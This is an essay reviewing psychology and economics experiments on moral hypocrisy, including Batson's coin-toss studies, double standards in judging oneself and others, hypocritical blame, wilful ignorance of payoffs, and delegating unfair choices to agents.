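Participants who let the experimenter toss the coin may have had another reason to do so. Young (2025), in *Losing a coin toss makes it feel less fair*, describes a series of studies by Rémy Furrer and colleagues with almost 6,000 people. Winners who had tossed the coin themselves felt guiltier, and thought the procedure less fair, than winners for whom someone else had tossed it. Leaving the toss to the experimenter might therefore be a way to enjoy a win with less guilt. But it carries a real risk of losing, and the losers in Furrer's studies were unhappier when somebody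 else had tossed the coin.

### Good intentions and their price

In a second version of the unpublished experiment, Batson told participants that they would receive mild but uncomfortable electric shocks if they did badly on the dull task. According to Sie, the share of coin users who let the experimenter toss fell from 80% to 25%, and half of the participants simply gave themselves the better task.

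This drop would be expected if the explanation is overpowered integrity, in which people mean to be fair but give up when they see what they stand to lose. A motive to appear moral explains the 80% in the first version much less well, but it may explain what many people did under threat of shocks. Three quarters of those who still wanted a toss now preferred to make it themselves, as someone planning to ignore a bad result would. So the threat of shocks seems to have led some people to be openly selfish and others to become hypocrites in Batson's sense, although most coin users had been willing to give up control when a raffle ticket was at stake. Batson's groups were usually small, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

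In *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?*, Batson and Thompson call setting morality aside whenever it would leave a person worse off "tantamount to having no real principles at all". That seems too strong. In the model Yu and colleagues use, almost everyone will let a stranger get more shocks for enough money, but a person who needs a lot of money for each shock plainly cares more about the stranger than one who needs very little. Similarly, someone who will risk a raffle ticket to be fair, but not an electric shock, still has a principle, though a limited one.

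A limit of this kind can also explain why someone would toss in good faith and then cheat. Suppose Marta values the ticket at 10 and acting fairly at 7. Taking the better task without tossing is worth 10 to her. Tossing the coin and obeying it is worth 7 plus an even chance of the ticket, or 12 on average, so she sincerely prefers to toss, and would accept a binding toss too. If she loses, obeying is worth 7 and cheating is worth 10. Her values haven't changed, but being fair now means giving up the whole ticket, whereas before the toss it meant giving up half a ticket on average. This can happen to anyone who values fairness at more than half of what the ticket is worth but less than all of it. If the threat of shocks raised the value of getting the better task to 30, tossing and obeying would be worth only 22, and Marta would not toss the coin.

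### Hoping to win

Lin and Miller also think that tossers start out sincere, but they put more weight on what people tell themselves after losing. In their account, a person tosses the coin hoping to get the better task with a clear conscience. If she loses, she reminds herself that nobody made her toss it and that she could have just taken the better task.

People first rated how happy various outcomes would make them on a seven-point scale. Winning the better task by a toss scored highest, at 5.91. Simply taking it scored 5.24, and losing it by a toss scored lowest, at 3.58, below giving it away on purpose. The high score for winning explains why a toss is tempting, but a fair toss would average only about 4.75, less than taking the task outright. On happiness alone, people would prefer the toss only if they thought they had more than about a 71% chance of winning. So the 62% who accepted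 a binding toss were probably either too optimistic about winning or willing to give up some happiness to be fair.

The calculation changes if the toss isn't binding. Someone who expects to override a loss does better by tossing as long as her rating after overriding would be 4.57 or above, even if she would feel noticeably worse than someone who had simply taken the task. These ratings therefore fit a calculating hypocrite about as well as a hopeful tosser, and the case for sincerity depends mostly on the people who accepted a binding toss. Lin and Reich, in *To Give or Not to Give?*, report a similar liking for chance in five studies of requests for help. They argue that some people like to leave the decision to chance because they are torn between losing time or money and thinking less well of themselves.

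Overpowered integrity and Lin and Miller's account are hard to tell apart, since in both a sincere person gives in. They differ in what should raise the override rate. If it depends on what people stand to lose by being fair, a bigger prize should produce more cheating. If it depends on excuses, people should cheat more when they have a good one, even if the prize stays the same. In their third study, Lin and Miller found that people thought it more justifiable to ignore an optional toss than a compulsory one. This supports their account, but it concerns what people find excusable rather than whether they cheat. A better test would make the toss compulsory for half of the participants and compare how many people in each half cheat after losing it.

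The last of their studies did look at behaviour. Participants could click one button to use the randomiser or another to skip it and assign the tasks themselves. Most of those who lost then assigned the tasks, supposedly following the result, and about half of them cheated. Some other losers went back and un-clicked the randomiser, then took the better task as if they had never used it. Including them raises the override rate above one half. Winners were much less likely to un-click, so the un-clicking was not just carelessness.

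A person who used the randomiser only to look fair would want to keep it on the record, so the participants who un-clicked seem to have changed their minds. They may also have been embarrassed and thought that open selfishness would look better to the researchers than cheating.

If excuses work, people who use them should feel fairly good about what they did. When Batson and colleagues secretly watched the tosses in 2002, the cheats did rate their decision as more moral than people who took the better task without tossing. Defever's results are less clear. His cheats averaged 5.06 and those who took the better task without tossing averaged 4.32, but with only 16 cheats the difference could easily be chance. When he asked for the most moral way to assign the tasks, 13 of the 16 named either an even-handed method such as the coin or giving the other person the better task. Whatever their excuse,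 most had not used it to change their principle, and the cheats' middling average suggests that it had not fully convinced them either.

### Whether anyone had a duty to toss

The explanations so far assume that a student who ignored the coin violated her own moral standards. Sie doubts this. She thinks people feel bound to offer someone an equal chance only when the two of them are undeniably in the same position. In her example of the bracelet among the spilled groceries, if a cereal box hides the bracelet from one of the two helpers, the other feels free to keep it, unless they are close friends. Eye contact can make the shared position undeniable, as when two drivers spot the same parking space and look at each other, but Batson's students never saw their partner.

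Sie suggests two ways participants might have misjudged their own principles. They may have wrongly thought that the equal-chance rule applied to them, because the experimenters had brought it up and implied that fairness was at issue. Or they may have been naming an ideal rather than a duty.

Defever's questionnaire gives some support to the second suggestion. Of his 161 students, 90 said that the most moral way to assign the tasks was to toss the coin or use some other even-handed method. But 25 said it was to give the other person the better task, which hardly anyone would call a duty. Only two said it was to take the better task oneself, and 13 said that the decision was not a moral matter. The answers show what students admired, but not whether they felt obliged to do it. Their guilt ratings do not settle this either, since students who took the better task averaged only 2.75 on a seven-point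 scale.

An experimenter could separate them by asking about each directly. Sie cites Tanner and Carlston's finding that people predict their own behaviour better when asked separately what they would do in an ideal world and what they will actually do. She thinks that Batson's participants, if asked this way, might have predicted quite accurately that they would take the better task. Her account, unlike the others, also predicts that if the two students met first and both asked for the better task, a toss should start to feel compulsory, and fewer people should skip it or ignore the result, even though the prize and the privacy of the toss were the same.

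Lin and Miller's third study fits Sie's view rather well. "I could have just taken it" might be a perfectly good reason if the participant was entitled to choose, but it was just as good a reason before the toss. A person who believed it all along could have taken the better task without tossing the coin, as 63 of Defever's students did, and Sie's objection may well clear most of them of hypocrisy. As with Marta, it is a weaker defense of the 16 who tossed, lost and took the better task anyway.

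Sie accepts that some of the cheats deceived themselves. She thinks they cared so much about acting morally that they adopted a rule they might have rejected on reflection, merely because someone had called it moral, and then persuaded themselves that they had followed it.

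## Judging others more harshly than oneself

Batson's students rated only their own decisions. Those who cheated in the 2002 study may have been lenient with themselves, or they may have thought that taking the better task wasn't very wrong for anyone. To find out which, researchers also need ratings of someone else who did the same thing. The psychologists Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno collected such ratings in two studies, published in 2007 and 2008. They measured a double standard, the difference between how people rated themselves and how they rated others, but called it moral hypocrisy.

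### The same choice by oneself and by a stranger

Participants in the 2007 study divided two tasks between themselves and a stranger. According to Jones (2011), one task was a brief survey and a photo hunt that took ten minutes, and the other was a set of logic puzzles followed by a tedious mental rotation task that took 45 minutes in total. Participants could assign the tasks at random or choose for themselves. Northeastern University (2007), where both psychologists worked, reported that about 88% gave themselves the easy task without randomising.

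Some participants then rated how fairly they had acted, and others rated a stranger who had made the same choice. Jones reports an average of about 4 on a seven-point scale for people's own choice and about 3 for a stranger's.

A 4 is the middle of the scale, so these people did not think they had been particularly fair, only somewhat fairer than a stranger who did the same. They had also not tried to look fair, since they skipped the random procedure, like the students who left Batson's coin in its wrapper. By Batson's definition, most of them were openly selfish rather than hypocritical.

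A difference in who did the rating may explain part of the gap, but only a small part. Only people who had taken the easy task could rate themselves for taking it, whereas those who rated a stranger presumably included a few who would have turned it down. Even if the missing 12% had all given the act the lowest possible rating, the average self-rating would have fallen only from 4 to about 3.6.

Ignorance is harder to rule out. A participant who had a class to get to could count that in her own favour, but she could not know whether the stranger had one too. Shea's test would require telling her that the stranger also had a class, and we cannot infer her response from two average ratings.

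Valdesolo and DeSteno also varied whether the person being judged belonged to the participant's group. They had participants estimate how often various events occur, then told each one that she was an "overestimator" or an "underestimator" and that the person she would judge was in the same category or the other one. Although the labels were meaningless, participants judged a member of their own category at least as mildly as they judged themselves, and judged a member of the other category more harshly than they judged a stranger with no label.

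### A replication with eight times as many people

The 2007 study had 76 participants. If the researchers divided them evenly among the four judgments (of oneself, a stranger, a member of one's own group and a member of the other group), each average came from about 19 people. With so few people per judgment, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals vary) or more, and few effects in social psychology are that large.

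Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, repeated the study online with 610 Americans after registering their plans. In a second experiment with 606 people, they replaced the meaningless groups with Democrats and Republicans.

The Association for Psychological Science (APS) describes the procedure in *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*. Participants guessed how many dots were on a screen, received one of the two labels at random and joined an online chat with three other people, some of whom had the other label. They then learned that either they or another participant would assign the tasks. One was an easy 8-minute picture test, and the other was 20 minutes of difficult logic problems. The researchers left "altruists", who had taken the harder task themselves, out of the analysis.

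The group effect found in 2007 did not reappear. On average, participants thought that people with the other label had assigned the tasks as fairly as people with their own. Only those who identified strongly with their label favoured their own group. The partisans, however, rated members of the opposing party as less fair than members of their own, regardless of how strong their affiliation was. So groups that people already care about can bias their judgment of a selfish act unrelated to politics, but a meaningless label does not seem to be enough for most people.

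The replication also does not support the original claim that people judge others more harshly than themselves. Participants in its first experiment rated people with the other label as about as fair as themselves, whereas participants in 2007 judged such people most harshly. If we routinely excuse in ourselves what we condemn in others, an experiment with 610 people should have found some sign of it.

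The participants had just chatted with each other, so they were not complete strangers. The hard task took only 12 minutes longer than the easy one, compared with 35 minutes in 2007, so there was less to condemn. And a person with the other label is not quite the same as a person with no label. These differences may explain the result, so the failed group pattern does not refute the simpler finding that people go easier on themselves than on a stranger. However, the 2007 ratings of 4 and 3 that support this finding come from roughly 40 people.

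### Rating fairness while remembering digits

If people do judge themselves more leniently than others, the leniency could be automatic or could take effort. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, the journalist Sharon Begley quotes DeSteno describing the first possibility as an "automatic, gut-level instinct to preserve our self-image". The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel sets out both possibilities in *Working to Ignore Our Vice* (2008). On one model, we see whatever we do as more or less all right and rationalise it later, if at all. On the other, we first see our own act as we would anyone else's, and then have to work to make ourselves look better.

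The 2008 study tested this by keeping some participants' minds busy while they judged fairness. Participants could again choose between an easy task and a tedious one, or they could let a computer assign the tasks at random, which the instructions said some people considered the fairest way. Schwitzgebel reports that 93% gave themselves the easy task. They then rated how fairly they had acted, some while keeping a string of seven digits in memory. Other participants instead watched an accomplice of the experimenters take the easy task and rated how fairly that person had acted.

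People who had no digits to remember rated their own choice as fairer than observers rated the same choice by someone else. The difference disappeared among people who were remembering digits. Jones notes that remembering digits made people harder on themselves rather than easier on others. DeSteno concluded that hypocrisy "stems from volitionally-guided justifications" and that people have a basic negative response to unfairness, whether they or others cause it (Northeastern University, 2008).

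The direction of the change supports this reading. Distraction can make people answer carelessly, but careless answers drift towards the middle of a scale. If people's ratings of themselves were already near the middle, as in 2007, carelessness would have left those ratings about where they were, rather than making people tougher on themselves in particular.

However, the result shows only that leniency takes thought, not that the thought is dishonest. A participant who took the easy task because she really had a class to get to would also need some attention to recall and weigh that reason. Remembering seven digits would interfere with good reasons as well as bad excuses. To distinguish the two, the experimenters could have given the observers the participants' own reasons and asked whether these excused the accomplice. If the thought is mostly excuse-making, though, calm reflection may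 give people a less honest view of their conduct, which is a problem for anyone who treats what a person endorses on reflection as her real commitment.

Participants also received the digits only after making their choice, so they chose without that distraction and had at least a short time to think of a justification before the rating began. Either they had not yet thought of one, or holding on to a justification takes effort even after a person has found it.

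*On the possibility of intuitive and deliberative processes working in parallel* proposes nearly the opposite of DeSteno's view. It holds that self-interested preferences influence people spontaneously and constantly, while fairness towards others takes more deliberation. Both views could be partly right, because wanting something is different from judging it. A person might choose the easy task without thinking and see just as quickly that this was unfair. But if noticing the unfairness took deliberation, people who were remembering digits should have judged themselves less harshly, and they judged themselves more harshly.

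### Digit memory, fatigue and bad moods

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*, retested the effect of a memory task with Chinese undergraduates. In their first study, 150 students rated how acceptable various everyday wrongs were. Each student judged some scenarios in which they committed the wrong themselves and others in which another person did. The researchers calculated each student's double standard by subtracting the rating for other people's acts from the rating for the student's own.

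One group kept strings such as "f594jn8" in mind while judging, and a control group remembered easy ones such as "3333333". A third group had first done the Stroop task, in which a person names the colour a word is printed in, for example saying "blue" when the word "red" is printed in blue. This takes continuous self-control, which is supposed to cause a fatigue that psychologists call ego depletion.

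The second study, with 208 students, added mood as a factor. Before judging, half of the students looked at frightening, violent and bloody pictures, and the other half looked at neutral ones. The third study, with 211 students, measured conduct instead. Students divided a picture-matching game and a set of maths problems between themselves and a fictitious partner, and 157 of them chose a random draw. The researchers had rigged the draw to give everyone the maths, so the share of these students who then reported taking the game is a direct measure of how many overrode the draw.

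| Measure in Sun and colleagues' studies | Control | Memory task | Mental fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double standard, Study 1 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 1.01 |
| Double standard, Study 2, neutral mood | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| Double standard, Study 2, bad mood | 0.99 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
| Override rate, Study 3, neutral mood | 48% (12 of 25) | 11% (3 of 28) | 74% (20 of 27) |
| Override rate, Study 3, bad mood | 80% (20 of 25) | 83% (19 of 23) | 79% (23 of 29) |

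The memory task removed the double standard among people in a neutral mood in both studies that measured it, as it had in 2008. It also seems to have made people more honest. The control group ignored the draw at close to the rate of about 0.4 that Defever and others found with real coins, but only three of the 28 students with strings to remember did so. In *Limited capacity to lie*, van 't Veer, Stel and van Beest (2014) had 173 people report die rolls for money and likewise found that a memory load interfered with dishonesty.

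Excuses need not explain this result, because a participant busy remembering "f594jn8" may report what the screen or the die shows simply because that is easiest. A better test would make following the draw take more effort than ignoring it.

The effect of fatigue is difficult to fit with DeSteno's account. If leniency towards oneself takes mental work, tired people should manage less of it, but the fatigued students had the largest double standards in the neutral condition. Sun and colleagues argue that memory tasks use up the capacity for reasoning, while fatigue uses up self-control and leaves people more focused on their own interests. That would make leniency the default, which self-control normally restrains, whereas DeSteno thinks the default is to judge oneself like anybody else. The two accounts might be compatible if timing matters. A student remembering a string is busy at the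 moment of judgment, whereas one who has finished the Stroop task is tired but free to find excuses, and may be less inclined to resist them.

The effect of mood is also hard to explain. Among students who had seen the unpleasant pictures, those with strings to remember showed a larger double standard than the control group. Sun and colleagues suggest that a bad mood restores deliberate thinking. This might explain why the memory task no longer reduced the double standard, but a task that occupies the mind still should not increase it. The researchers also suggest that a conflict between mood and memory load could itself trigger deliberation, but they did not test this and describe their explanations as mainly inferential.

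The size of the effects is another reason for doubt. In the first study, a student's group accounted for 62% of the variation in double-standard scores. Dong, Kupfer and colleagues (2022) took 4% as the average for social psychology when they planned an experiment for *Being good to look good*. The fatigue and memory groups differed by 3.1 standard deviations, more than men and women differ in height. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student from the fatigue group would have a larger double standard than one from the memory group about 99 times in 100.

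But when Sun's team asked students how much the memory task had interfered with their reading of the stories, those with difficult strings gave an average rating of 2.9 out of 7, compared with 2.1 for those with easy ones. It would be surprising if such a mild distraction almost completely removed a bias in nearly everyone. Ego depletion is also in doubt, because large replications across many laboratories have found that its effect on self-control is small or close to zero.

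Sun and colleagues say that sampling error or outliers may have contributed to the large effects, and they recommend preregistered replications. The memory task worked in the same direction as in 2008, which gives that result some support. The figures in the table are probably too large, and the results for fatigue and mood need repeating before they can support a theory.

### People who describe themselves as moral

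If people are lenient with themselves because they want to look good, those who care most about their reputation should have the widest double standards. Dong and Kupfer's group first tested this using answers that 34,323 people in 25 countries gave to the European Social Survey in 2004. People who said they valued helping and understanding others judged acts such as exaggerating an insurance claim more harshly. This link was slightly stronger among people who also wanted respect and admiration. For each extra point on the scale of moral values, their condemnation rose by 0.10 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.07 for people who cared less about respect and admiration.

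These people also reported committing fewer such acts, so the survey does not show a double standard. They may have lived by their principles, or they may have told the interviewer what sounded good. Experiments with 700 people provide better evidence, because the researchers could compare how participants judged the same wrongs when committed by themselves and by others. Participants who described themselves as more moral condemned others more than themselves, mainly if they were also concerned about their reputation. As with Batson's scores for personal responsibility, people's descriptions of their own morality were a poor guide to how they treated their own failings.

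### Blaming others for one's own choices

The observers in the 2008 study had never faced the choice they judged, so those who rated a stranger's selfishness harshly might well have behaved better themselves. To detect hypocritical blame, researchers need to see the same person both act and judge.

In *Neural and Cognitive Signatures of Guilt Predict Hypocritical Blame*, Yu, Contreras-Huerta and several co-authors (2022) scanned the brains of 62 adults in the UK who were trading money against electric shocks for a stranger, the set-up used to estimate κ, a person's aversion to harming others. Participants believed that the shocks were real and that the experimenters would carry out one of their choices at the end. A week or more later, they saw a series of choices in which somebody had always taken the more harmful option, and rated each choice from "not at all" to "extremely" blameworthy.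 They did not know that they had faced the same 72 choices themselves.

For each choice, the researchers multiplied the blame that a participant gave by the probability, estimated from the κ model, that she would have taken the harmful option herself. Her score for hypocritical blame is the sum:

H = Σ bᵢpᵢ

where bᵢ is her blame for choice i and pᵢ is her own probability of making it. If she gives 80 points of blame out of 100 for something she would do nine times in ten, this adds 72 to the total. The same blame for something she would do one time in ten adds only 8.

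By this measure, 97% of participants showed some hypocritical blame, but that figure means little because the score is more useful for comparing people than for counting hypocrites. H is a product rather than a difference, so anyone who sometimes takes the harmful option and gives it any blame scores above zero. Someone who thinks it slightly wrong to give a small shock for a lot of money, and occasionally does it, is hardly a hypocrite but would still score above zero.

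The researchers also asked 188 people in the United States what they thought of participants who blamed others for a harmful choice they had also made. These observers considered them hypocritical, immoral and untrustworthy. Contrary to a common suspicion, the scanner data suggested that such people do not just pretend to hold the standard to look good. People with higher scores reported feeling more conflicted while choosing. They also showed stronger responses to moral standards in the lateral prefrontal cortex, at the side of the front of the brain, and more of the brain activity associated with guilt.

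Participants reported feeling conflicted, but their guilt was inferred from brain activity. Activity that usually accompanies guilt can also accompany other unpleasant states, such as worry about what the experimenters will think. Still, a person who cared nothing for the stranger would have little reason to feel conflicted about taking the money, and the scans are consistent with the reports.

Another explanation is that some participants changed their minds between choosing and judging. The delay was 13 days or longer for half of the participants, and 74 days for at least one. Someone who felt bad about the shocks may have decided later that she should not have given them. If she then blames other people for doing the same, Rossi would not call that hypocritical in itself. The experimenters could have checked by giving participants the choices again after the judgments. Someone who had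 changed her mind would now take less money, while a hypocritical blamer would choose as before.

Participants never rated their own choices, so a high score does not imply a double standard either. The signs of guilt make it rather plausible that some high scorers blamed themselves as much as they blamed anyone else. The two designs could therefore identify different people.

### Weakness of will or indifference

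If hypocritical blamers feel conflicted, they might be weak-willed, or they might care about other people enough to feel uneasy but not enough to act on it. In *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation*, Contreras-Huerta, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence by measuring how hard such people would work for someone else.

In the same session as the blame ratings, participants did a task with a handle that measured grip force. In each round they could rest for one credit or squeeze the handle for two to ten credits. The squeeze had to reach between 30% and 70% of their maximum force for at least one second. Half the time the credits went to the participant, and half the time they went to an anonymous stranger, who was not the person from the shock experiment.

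People who scored higher for hypocritical blame were about as willing as others to work for themselves, but less willing to work for the stranger. The difference was clearest when the squeeze was fairly easy and the stranger stood to gain a lot. It disappeared at the highest levels of effort because hardly anyone wanted to work that hard for a stranger.

At first sight this looks more like indifference than weakness of will. Someone who sincerely wants to help but finds the effort too much should fall short mainly when helping is hard, yet these people fell short when it was easy. Suppose a squeeze takes Marta 3 units of effort and earns a stranger 8 credits. If she values a stranger's credit half as much as her own, the squeeze is worth 4 to her and she makes it. If she values it a quarter as much, the squeeze is worth only 2 and she rests. When the squeeze takes 7 units of effort, she rests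 in both cases. So people who care less about strangers will differ from the rest in the easy rounds, which is where Contreras-Huerta and colleagues found the difference.

A greater dislike of effort on other people's behalf would produce much the same choices. If the easy squeeze feels like 5 units rather than 3 when a stranger benefits, Marta will rest even if she values the stranger's credits half as much as her own. She would rest anyway if the squeeze were hard. Contreras-Huerta and colleagues think people may respond both less to what the stranger gains and more to the effort.

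The researchers also found that hypocritical blamers squeezed less hard for the stranger once they had agreed to work, and suggest that these people's concern for others may be "superficial". That seems too harsh. Any squeeze that passed the required level earned the full reward, so extra force earned the stranger nothing. Participants succeeded in 96.9% of the rounds they worked for the stranger, compared with 98.3% of the rounds they worked for themselves. High scorers on hypocritical blame did fail somewhat more often when working for the stranger, but the researchers point out that there were so few failures that a handful of people could account for the result.

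The link between blame and effort may also be less specific than it looks. Because of how H is calculated, people who give more shocks tend to score higher on it, so the finding could mean only that people who are readier to harm strangers are also less ready to help them. Contreras-Huerta and colleagues found little correlation (0.10) between aversion to shocking others and willingness to work for them, though with 61 people they could not exclude a true correlation of about 0.3. They also included κ in their statistical model of the choices, but this does not fully solve the problem. In the model, κ could only raise or lower how much a person worked overall, while hypocritical blame predicted the gap between working for oneself and working for a stranger.

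The two papers share participants and scores for hypocritical blame, so they cannot confirm each other as separate experiments could. The 2025 analysis included 61 of the earlier paper's 62 participants. It excluded one person who had never chosen to work for the stranger and so had produced no squeezes to analyse. The exclusion makes statistical sense, but it removed the clearest case of indifference in the sample.

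None of the other 61 was completely indifferent. They worked for the stranger in many rounds, including some hard ones, and gained nothing by it. Together with the reports of conflict, this makes it unlikely that hypocritical blamers as a group merely pretend to have standards. Contreras-Huerta and colleagues think that everybody cares about others to some extent, and that hypocritical blamers lie at one end of a continuum because they are more sensitive to the effort of helping.

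This does not show weakness of will in Davidson's sense, however, because someone can feel torn about giving shocks and still conclude that the money is worth it. The handle task is even less informative. Participants had blamed people for hurting a stranger for profit, and resting instead of earning a stranger eight credits does not break a rule against that. Few people think they have a duty to squeeze a handle for someone they will never meet. If hypocritical blamers saw no such duty, they did not violate their own principles by resting.

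A study of honesty used brain scans in a similar way. According to Nautilus' *Is This Where Morality Lives in the Brain*, people could earn more by being dishonest, and then rated how moral their own and other people's behaviour was. Those who judged themselves and others alike showed more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in decisions. PsyPost's *The neuroscience of hypocrisy points to a communication breakdown in the brain*, which appears to describe the same study, reports that in inconsistent people this region had weaker connections to other brain regions while they were making their own choices. This pattern might mean that a person fails to apply a standard she holds, but it might equally mean that she gives honesty little weight, so the scans do not settle the matter either.

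The most likely explanation for the shock and effort results is that people have a modest concern for strangers, enough to make them uneasy, but a fairly small reward can outweigh it. Some participants were probably also weak-willed. An experimenter could look for them by asking, just before each choice, which option the participant thinks she ought to take, and by offering beforehand to lock in the less harmful option for the whole session. Participants who expect to give in against their better judgment have a reason to accept that offer, unlike those who are content to take the money and will later blame others for doing the same.

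## Avoiding information and delegating the unfair act

A student who lost Batson's coin toss but still took the better task had to ignore the result or find an excuse for ignoring it. Someone who suspects that being fair will leave them worse off may find it easier to avoid finding out, or to let somebody else do the unfair part. Economists and psychologists have studied both behaviors, mostly with small sums of money instead of dull tasks.

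### A payoff nobody has to look at

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, had participants choose between two options that paid both them and a stranger. Suppose Marta is choosing. She knows from the start that option A pays her $6 and option B pays her $5. The stranger's payment depends on which of two equally likely versions of the game she is playing.

| Marta's choice | If their interests conflict | If their interests coincide |
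|---|---|---|
| A | $6 for Marta, $1 for the stranger | $6 for Marta, $5 for the stranger |
| B | $5 for Marta, $5 for the stranger | $5 for Marta, $1 for the stranger |

One group of participants saw from the outset that their interests conflicted with the stranger's, and 74% of them chose B, giving up $1 so that the stranger would get $4 more. Another group did not know which version they were in but could find out by clicking a button. *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44% of them chose without clicking. Among those whose interests did conflict, only 37% chose B.

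Among the people who clicked and found a conflict, 75% chose B, much like the first group. None of the people who had the same conflict but didn't click chose B. Judging from the percentages, though, each version had only about 16 people. Those who didn't click should be counted together across the two versions, because none of them knew which version they were in. By the same arithmetic, there were 14 of them, and 12 chose A.

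Choosing A is also reasonable for someone who hasn't looked. Option B would cost her $1 and is as likely to leave the stranger $4 worse off as $4 better off, so any unfairness lies in her decision not to click.

If Marta clicks and then does whatever is best for the stranger, she earns $5.50 on average and the stranger gets $5. If she takes A without looking, she earns $6 and the stranger gets $3 on average. By clicking, she would therefore give up 50 cents to get the stranger $2, the same rate of exchange as giving up $1 to get the stranger $4 when the payoffs are visible. Someone willing to pay that price when she can see the payoffs should also be willing to click, unless she dislikes clicking itself or would rather not be in a position where she has to pay. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people who act fairly do so mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or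 to others. This is close to what Batson means by moral hypocrisy.

Clicking a button takes a little effort and slightly delays the money. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed both problems by giving students two folders, one that showed the stranger's payoffs and one that hid them. Opening either took the same time and effort, and the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. Even so, 53% opened the folder that hid the payoffs. When interests conflicted, 22% chose the fair option, compared with 78% of students who were not offered a way to hide the payoffs. These percentages are consistent with groups of only nine people, but chance alone would produce so large a drop only about 3% of the time.

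Larger samples confirm that many people avoid learning how their choices affect others, but the effect on their generosity is smaller. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in games of this kind. On average, 40% avoided the information, and the chance to avoid it reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points, compared with 37 points in 2007. *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, a Scientific American article by members of the same team, gives the underlying rates of altruistic choice as 55% when people knew the consequences and 39% when they could stay ignorant.

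The article's breakdown of that 39% is puzzling. It reports that 60% of those who stayed ignorant took the larger payment at their partner's expense, as did 36% of those who asked for the information. With 40% of people ignorant, about 54% of choices would be altruistic, which is almost no drop. The 39% would fit if nearly everyone who stayed ignorant took the larger payment, as in 2007. Averages from different sets of studies need not combine exactly, but this discrepancy is large, and the 60% is probably the unreliable figure.

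The average rate of ignorance also combines very different situations, with rates ranging from 16% to 73% in the 14 studies that Grossman and Hua compared. Putting the question about information and the choice of payment on separate screens reduced ignorance substantially in one set of experiments but made almost no difference in another. Some studies, including work with Norwegian participants, did not find the usual effect.

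### Excuses, indifference and inattention

Marta may leave the payoff hidden because she wants an excuse, because she plans to take the $6 in any case and has no use for the information, or because she can't be bothered to click.

People who clicked to see the payoffs were seven percentage points more generous than people who saw them automatically, or about 62% against 55%, according to Scientific American. If failing to click were random, those who clicked would be a fair sample of everyone, and the two groups would be equally generous. The researchers argue that confusion, laziness or indifference alone would not produce this difference, so some people must stay ignorant to protect themselves from their own judgment.

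The argument works against confusion and laziness as explanations, as long as selfish people are no lazier than generous ones, but not against indifference. People who care nothing for the stranger have no reason to click, and when they don't, those who do click are more generous on average, even though no one needs an excuse.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of how the people who stay ignorant would have acted if told the payoffs. If the rate of fair choices is 62% among the 60% who look and 55% overall, it has to be about 45% among the other 40%. So out of every 100 participants, roughly 40 stay ignorant, of whom about 22 would have taken the larger payment anyway and about 18 would have been fair. Indifference can explain why the 22 didn't look, but the 18 must have had some other reason.

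Exley and Kessler (2021) tested whether that reason was an excuse in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*. They kept the game the same but gave the decider's payment to a third person. Looking could no longer reveal a conflict between her own money and fairness, so she had nothing to gain from ignorance. Anyone who still avoided the information must have been lazy, inattentive, confused or reluctant to choose between other people.

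Many participants still avoided the information when their own money wasn't at stake. From experiments with 4,626 people, Exley and Kessler estimate that concern for one's image explains at most 19% to 34% of the ignorance in the original game. The online participants played for cents, which might have encouraged laziness, but results were similar among undergraduates who played for the original dollar amounts. Even these percentages may be too high, because a selfish person who doesn't care about her image has no use for the information when her own money is at stake but might look when it isn't, which would widen the difference in avoidance between the two versions.

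With an average ignorance rate of 40%, their estimate means that at most 8 to 14 people in every 100 avoid information for the sake of their image. That is fewer than the 18 who would have been fair if told, so some of those 18 were probably just careless. Exley and Kessler point out that a person can have an innocent reason for not looking and then be pleasantly surprised that she can take the larger payment without knowing that it hurts anyone.

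The British Psychological Society describes two studies that suggest a higher estimate. Participants first said how altruistic they were, and only then were asked whether they wanted the information. They could no longer pretend that they would have been generous had they known, and 80% were willing to find out, compared with the usual 60%. This suggests that excuses account for about half of all ignorance. But people who have just called themselves altruistic may also want to live up to the description, as the participants whom Dong and colleagues flattered seem to have done. The 80% figure could therefore overstate how many would otherwise look.

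The effect of default settings fits both laziness and a wish to think well of oneself. Grossman and Hua report that ignorance fell sharply when participants had to choose it actively, and fell further when the game revealed the payoffs unless they opted out. Lazy people would stick with whatever requires no action, but it is also harder to think well of oneself after actively choosing not to know. Grossman and Hua favour the self-image explanation for part of the effect, because people readily choose to learn the payoffs, even when ignorance is the default, if ignorance no longer excuses a selfish choice. They also accept that inattention and limited memory may account for a sizable share.

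The evidence as a whole suggests that some of the people who don't look are seeking an excuse, but probably only a minority, so it is risky to call any particular person a hypocrite for failing to click. Marta's reason also matters little to the stranger, who gets $1 whether she was careless or deliberately avoided the information.

### Hiring an agent to share the money

A person can know that an act is unfair and leave someone else to do it. Batson's students came close to this in 1997 when they accepted an experimenter's assignment more readily if it favoured them. In *Virtue Preferences*, Konow treats staying ignorant and delegating as parts of one puzzle, which is why people behave less morally when the situation changes in a way that seems morally irrelevant. Konow explains both partly by how salient morality is when people choose.

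*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Dividing money takes no expertise, so participants lacked the usual reason for hiring an agent, which is that the agent can do the job better. Recipients received significantly less when agents made the decision, and in many cases close to nothing.

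The person who hires such an agent never has to say that the recipient should get nothing, because she can keep the agent whose decisions suit her. Some participants may have wanted more sharing than their agents chose, since an agent who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be stingy without being asked. But participants chose agents repeatedly, so those who disliked the results could have hired a different one.

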